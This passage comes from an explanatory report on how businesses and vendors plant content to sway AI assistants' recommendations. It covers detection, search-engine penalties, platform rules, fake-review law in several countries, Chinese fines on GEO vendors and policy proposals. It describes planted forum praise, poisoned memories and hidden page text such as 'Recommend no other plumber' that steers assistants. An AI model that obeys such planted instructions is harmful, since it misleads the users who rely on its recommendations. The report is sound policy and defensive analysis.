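| Shared devices and logins behind the posts | No | Yes | No |
| Pages retrieved but not cited | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Notes in a user's memory | Only if the user shares them | No | Yes |
| Payment for the post | Only through a leak or a test purchase | Seldom | Seldom |

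A list of citations leaves out most of what an assistant found. OpenAI's API lists the pages its search returned. In the shopping study, these averaged 37 per answer, and the answer cited about three of them. Google's API doesn't return the full set. A planted page can affect an answer without being cited, and an outsider then usually can't connect the two. On the ordinary ChatGPT website, users who weren't logged in couldn't see which model had answered.

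Zhang and colleagues could measure the effect of their planted comments only on open-source agents, whose search results they controlled. An AI company also controls its own assistant's search results, so it can remove a suspect page, run the question again many times and see whether the recommendation changes.

Poisoned memories are the hardest to study from outside, because tests can't find them without access to a real user's account. Researchers can ask users to share their memories, as 80 ChatGPT users did for Abhisek Dash's study, but people who volunteer may not resemble those who click "Summarize with AI" buttons.

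Auditors and researchers may get better access to data in Europe. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to independent audits and to rules on researchers' access to data. How much they can learn will depend partly on which records OpenAI keeps. Martinez recommends that AI search companies keep logs linking answers to their sources, and that audits compare the effects on different kinds of businesses. An auditor could use such logs to check whether a defense had removed a vendor's planted posts or the websites of small plumbing firms.

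## Penalties, platform rules and law

Detecting planted praise does little good if whoever planted it can shrug off the consequences. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they might gain against the punishment they expect, and the same reasoning applies here. A campaign pays when

*G* > *C* + *pL*,

where *G* is the gain it is expected to bring, *C* is its cost, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss if that happens. Suppose Harlow & Daughter is thinking of putting invented customers on its own website, and a vendor is thinking of posting similar praise for a client from throwaway forum accounts. All the figures are invented.

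| | Harlow & Daughter, on its own website | Vendor, on throwaway accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (*G*) | $6,000 in extra profit | $1,000 fee |
| Cost (*C*) | $500 | $100 |
| Loss if caught (*L*) | $40,000 in profit from customers who find the firm through search | $200 for new accounts |
| Chance of getting caught that removes the profit | 14% | None |

The plumber should give up the idea once the chance of getting caught exceeds (6,000 − 500)/40,000, or about 14%. For the vendor, the same calculation gives 900/200, or 450%, so the vendor makes money even if the forum bans its accounts every time. If a refund clause gave the client the $1,000 back whenever the posts disappeared, the vendor would stand to lose $1,200, and a 75% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it.

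Harlow & Daughter could also pay the vendor $1,000 to gain the same $6,000. If the forum deleted the posts, the firm would lose only the fee, because its own website breaks no rules. Penalties on websites therefore discourage a firm from cheating on its own pages but give it a reason to pay somebody else to cheat elsewhere.

### What Google can take away

Google added AI answers to its definition of search spam, which had previously mentioned only deceiving users or manipulating its systems "into ranking content highly". *Google Launches June 2026 Spam Update, Second of the Year* (2026), an article from the marketing agency TechWyse, dates the addition to May 15, 2026. Google described the change as a clarification of existing rules, according to Schwartz in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

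A site that breaks Google's rules can rank lower in search results or disappear from them. Google's software imposes most of these penalties, and its staff impose others by hand, which Google calls manual actions. If the owner keeps breaking the rules through new sites or subdomains, Google may remove more of the owner's pages and exclude the site from features such as Top Stories. Penalized sites used to stay in AI answers for a few days. Search Engine Roundtable reported that the consultant Glenn Gabe checked one in 2026 and found that it had already disappeared from AI Overviews and from AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

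These measures could ruin a plumber who breaks the rules on the firm's own website, but they have little effect on a vendor paid to post on Reddit. Google classes a spammy forum post as "user-generated spam", a problem for the forum, and acknowledges that the forum's owner often doesn't know about the post. Google also forbids forum comments with links designed to raise a ranking, but a comment can praise a plumber by name without a link. Google can act against practices it hasn't listed, but it would still have to find out which business had paid for the comment.

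### Enforcement since May

Google rolled out a spam update from June 24 to 26, 2026, according to *Google’s June Spam Update Is Complete* (TechWyse, 2026). Google called it "a normal spam update" in the announcement quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2026) and introduced no new policies with it, so there is little reason to think it was aimed at AI manipulation in particular, although TechWyse, an agency, reads it as a warning about AI answers. An August update reportedly hit mass-produced AI content, according to *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026). The year's fourth spam update began in September and finished in October.

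Google's staff also seem to be imposing more penalties by hand. *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Marie Haynes, a consultant who went from almost no requests for help with these "manual actions" to several a week. The penalties were usually for thin, mass-produced or purely spammy content, and most of the sites belonged to long-established businesses. Another consultant, Daniel Foley Carter, described sites losing more than 90% of their traffic overnight. Both consultants earn money from such cases, and neither can see how many penalties Google imposes in total.

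The best evidence about AI answers concerns companies that rank themselves first on their own lists. Search Engine Land reported that early in 2026, several well-known software companies with many such lists lost 30% to 50% of their search visibility within weeks, although Google had confirmed no update. GSQi's *Core Roars Back* (2026) reports that sites hit in January also lost visibility in Gemini and ChatGPT, and that none of those it checked had recovered by Google's May update.

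By October, Google's AI Overviews had cut their citations of self-promoting lists by 38%, according to Lily Ray's count (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). When they did cite one, they left its publisher out of the recommendations 83% of the time, up from 69% in Ray's spring count. Rijo points out that Ray sells advice to companies that Google has penalized, but the counts are specific enough for others to check.

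Some of these losses began months before Google changed its policy, so the new wording can't have caused them. All the losses affected companies' own pages. There is no comparable evidence that Google has penalized a business for planting praise on someone else's site.

### Rules for customers and rules for websites

Microsoft has the clearest rule against hidden instructions to AI models. Bing's guidelines for site owners forbid text meant as a prompt injection against the language models Bing uses, and Bing can demote or remove sites that break this rule. Copilot searches with Bing, so these sites can also lose their place in Copilot's answers.

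OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity mainly regulate the people who use their products. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from generating fake reviews with Claude, and OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans deceit and spam. A vendor that writes its reviews with ChatGPT therefore risks losing its account, but it can open a new one or switch to an open model, which no provider can cut off.

None of these three companies appears to publish penalties for websites that manipulate its answers. They can still stop using a site, and may do so often. But an unannounced penalty does not deter anyone, and an honest firm that is dropped by mistake receives no notice and has nowhere to appeal. Google at least notifies a site's owner of a manual action and accepts requests to reconsider it.

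### Paid posting on forums, wikis and review sites

Reddit's sitewide rules ban spam, vote manipulation and using new accounts to evade a ban. Reddit can delete posts, accounts and entire communities, as it did with OtterlyAI's four communities. These penalties cost a vendor about as much as the $200 in the table.

Wikipedia allows paid editing, but since 2014 its terms of use have required paid editors to disclose their employer, client and affiliation. In 2015 volunteers on the English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts they linked to one undisclosed paid-editing operation. Some of its editors had charged businesses for articles and then for protecting them. The accounts were easy to replace, but the volunteers also deleted more than 200 articles, so the clients lost what they had paid for.

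When Yelp has strong evidence that a business bought reviews, it penalizes the business by putting a warning on its page, usually for 90 days. Potential customers see the warning, so it does real harm to a business such as a plumber's. For the first warnings, in 2012, a Yelp employee posed as a reviewer for hire and collected offers of payment, which were better proof than the text of a review could have provided.

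### Who is liable for a fake review

Laws against deceiving consumers covered fake reviews long before AI assistants existed, and several governments have recently added specific bans.

| Law | Who can be liable | The assistant's operator | Case about AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 21, 2024 | Businesses that write or sell fake reviews, or buy them when they should know better | Not for merely hosting reviews | None known |
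| US Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023 | The advertiser, its agency and the paid poster | Only if it takes part in the promotion | None known |
| US Lanham Act of 1946 | Anyone who promotes goods or services commercially with false claims | Unlikely unless it joins in | None known |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, consumer rules in force since April 6, 2025 | Traders that submit or commission fake reviews, or help others to do so | Possibly, as a publisher of review information | None known |
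| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, with amendments that apply since May 28, 2022 | Traders that submit or commission fake reviews | Yes, if it hides payments for a higher ranking | None known |
| China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised version in force since October 15, 2025 | The business and any vendor that helps it | Depends on its control and fault | Two fines in 2026 |

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and payments that depend on whether a review is favorable. It also bans a company from passing off a website it controls as a source of independent opinions about the kind of product it sells. This last ban could apply to a network of fake buyer's guides, but probably not to Shopify's rankings of e-commerce platforms, because they appear under Shopify's name.

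A court can impose a civil penalty for each violation, set at $53,088 in 2025, if the business knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule. If a court counted ten fake reviews as ten violations, Harlow & Daughter could owe more than $530,000. With a penalty that large, a chance of getting caught of just over 1% would be enough to deter the business. But the chance that the FTC will pursue one plumber in Easterby is probably far below 1%. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters about possible violations to ten companies.

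The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover paid praise even when it is true. Endorsers must disclose any connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. A truthful paid forum comment breaks the guides if the commenter doesn't disclose the payment. Under the guides, agencies and review brokers can also be liable for endorsements they know or should know are deceptive. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of a general ban on deception, so the FTC still has to prove a breach of that ban.

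In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. British law also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out, and this duty extends to information derived from reviews. An assistant's summary of reviews may count as such information, although no court appears to have decided this. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law is unsettled on whether this protection also covers text written by a model.

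The EU's ban on undisclosed paid ranking is aimed at search services that take money for a higher ranking without disclosing it. A business that does GEO by paying a forum poster gives the assistant's operator nothing, so the operator has no payment to disclose. To act against the business, the authorities would have to use the separate ban on fake reviews.

### When only a machine reads the lie

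A fake review on Reddit is illegal even if no assistant finds it, because people can read it too. The difficult cases involve text that no customer sees. Suppose Harlow & Daughter hides text in its page's code falsely saying that the firm won an award, and an assistant repeats the claim to a customer. Under the FTC's general test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. That test could plausibly apply here because the customer was misled about the award, even though a machine delivered the claim.

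These laws are harder to apply to a hidden instruction such as "Recommend no other plumber", because it makes no false claim. European and British law may be better suited to it, since both also prohibit practices that fall short of honest professional conduct and distort consumers' decisions, even without a false claim.

The closest American precedents come from companies' suits under the Lanham Act. In *Vitamins Online v. Heartwise*, a food supplement maker had told employees to vote favorable Amazon reviews "helpful", which moved them up the page, and had given away products in return for reviews. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that this was false advertising, along with an order to hand over about $9.5 million in profits. The votes were a signal to Amazon's software and misled shoppers about how many impartial customers had found a review useful, even though they made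 no claim about the supplements.

In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a supplement company to proceed with a suit alleging that the publisher of a supposedly independent guidebook had secretly taken money from a rival to rank that rival first. A plumber who lost customers after AI assistants repeated praise planted by a competitor could make a similar argument. The plumber would have to show that the praise was false or misleading and that it caused the loss. Causation is hard to prove when an assistant gives different answers to the same question.

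Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that a Chinese regulator who punishes an invented ranking as false promotion doesn't necessarily have to prove that an assistant cited it or that a customer believed it. If the regulator instead accuses a firm of disrupting the AI service, it has to prove technical interference, and an assistant that repeats a falsehood hasn't necessarily been disrupted in the legal sense. As evidence, they would accept repeated tests over a period together with records of what the firm posted, but not a single strange answer.

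### Two fines of 50,000 yuan

Chinese regulators have already punished GEO vendors. In May 2026, after the televised investigation of the invented fitness tracker, officials in Beijing's Chaoyang district inspected a vendor called Baifu Technology. *6块荣誉牌匾是假的* (National Business Daily, 2026) reports that they found six plaques for awards such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry", which the company had bought for 2,400 yuan. The company had also published two invented figures, a 49% market share and a 99% customer renewal rate, and paid media brokers to spread them so that AI search would rank it higher. The regulator fined it 50,000 yuan, roughly $7,000.

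The fine was only for what Baifu had said about itself, as the company pointed out in its apology. Investigators had also found that Baifu used AI tools to write articles for clients, placed them through brokers without checking whether they were true, and promised clients a position among an assistant's first three or five recommendations. Baifu had served 27 companies, so the fine comes to about 1,850 yuan ($260) per client, which a vendor could treat as a cost of doing business.

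The second case involved manipulating AI recommendations more directly. In October, Shenzhen's regulator fined another vendor the same amount. To make AI models more likely to cite its promotional material, the vendor had tested which kinds of content they prefer, invented industry scores and posted them on several social platforms, according to IT Home's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026). The regulator treated this as false promotion under Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and Article 8 of the rules on unfair competition online. The reports don't mention a penalty for a client in either case.

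Exposure alone had not stopped the trade. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the March broadcast had made more people aware of the trade. Vendors who used to sell influence over AI answers now offered "source management" or more accurate brand recognition. The article appeared days before news of the Beijing fine, so it can't show whether fines work better.

China also has voluntary standards for GEO, covering how vendors measure visibility, what they charge, what their contracts contain and what counts as manipulation (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*). Such standards can help an honest client choose a vendor, but a client who wants fake reviews will pick one that ignores them.

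### Proposals and their risks

In a position paper on GEO, Wen, Zhang and colleagues recommend labels for commercial ties, and they want assistants to have a "Why this answer" panel and a button that brings up alternative evidence. They want regulators to require AI companies to describe in general terms which sources are eligible and how the system selects among them. They also propose that assistants demote or exclude sources involved in undisclosed promotion, and that AI companies give outside researchers controlled access for tests.

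They argue that such rules will be needed even if filters improve. Filters are meant to catch false or malicious content, they say, but much commercial promotion is accurate, so a filter would let it through without revealing who paid. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure but a weaker one for penalties, since accurate promotion does less harm.

Audits look like the cheapest of these proposals. Wen and colleagues suggest asking several assistants a fixed set of questions daily for two weeks and then weekly, and recording the answers and citations. They estimate that 10,000 questions would cost $73 with Gemini 3 Flash and $325 with GPT-5.4. Those prices are for developer (API) access, though, which can give different answers from those ordinary users get.

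#### False accusations

Demoting sources for covert promotion requires recognizing it, and the available detectors make many mistakes. Haynes's clients may be an example of such mistakes, since most were established businesses, but an established business can still fill its website with worthless pages.

Deciding whether a vendor is liable requires less guessing from the text. Chen Bing and Zhu propose that businesses and vendors keep records of what they wrote, where they posted it and when. They would hold the business mainly responsible if it ordered the falsehood or knowingly allowed it, and the vendor responsible if it made up the data or knowingly helped. An assistant's operator would not be liable for everything the assistant quotes, but it could not avoid liability just because its technology is neutral. Honest vendors could easily comply, but dishonest ones would keep false records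 or none, so the requirement would help most if failing to keep a record were itself an offense.

It is also unclear how far liability should extend beyond the vendor. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed reviews from almost no information, alleging that it gave customers the means to deceive. The FTC set aside the resulting order in December 2025, concluding that the complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. It is reasonable to distinguish a general writing tool from a vendor that also posts the reviews, because the vendor knows it isn't the customer it pretends to be.

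#### Framing by rivals

If search engines and assistants penalized whichever business the planted posts praised, a rival could pay for clumsy praise of Harlow & Daughter to get it penalized. Suppose the posts cost $1,000, and a penalty would cost Harlow & Daughter $40,000 in profit, a tenth of which would go to the rival. The rival would gain $4,000 from a penalty, so it would profit on average if the chance of one were above 25%, and stricter enforcement would make the tactic more profitable.

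Ignoring suspicious posts, as Google came to do with spam links, avoids this problem because it lowers *G* instead of raising *L*. Heavy penalties on the business that benefits make sense only with evidence that it paid for the posts.

#### Control by a few platforms

Stricter enforcement would also give more power to Google, which writes the rules, decides who has broken them and sells ads to those businesses. An AI company that sells ads has the same conflict of interest, because a business that can no longer appear in its assistant's answers may buy ads beside them.

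Europe has put some limits on this power. After publishers complained about Google's site reputation rule and the European Commission opened an inquiry, Google stopped applying manual penalties under the rule to results shown in the European Economic Area. It may instead rank a third party's section separately from the rest of the publisher's site. Site owners in the area also get faster reviews and fuller explanations, and some can take disputes to mediation. A business that ChatGPT has stopped recommending doesn't have even these modest rights.

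#### Test purchases

Regulators could avoid several of these problems by buying campaigns themselves, as the Fudan researchers did for $14. A regulator that orders fake reviews for an invented firm knows that the reviews are false, who paid for them and who posted them, so it can't mistake an honest business for a cheat, and no rival can frame anyone. Regular purchases would also make a vendor more likely to be caught, whereas bans on individual accounts hardly affect that risk. The penalty would then have to exceed what the vendor earns from all its clients, and the regulator would have to collect it, which is difficult if the vendor is in another country.
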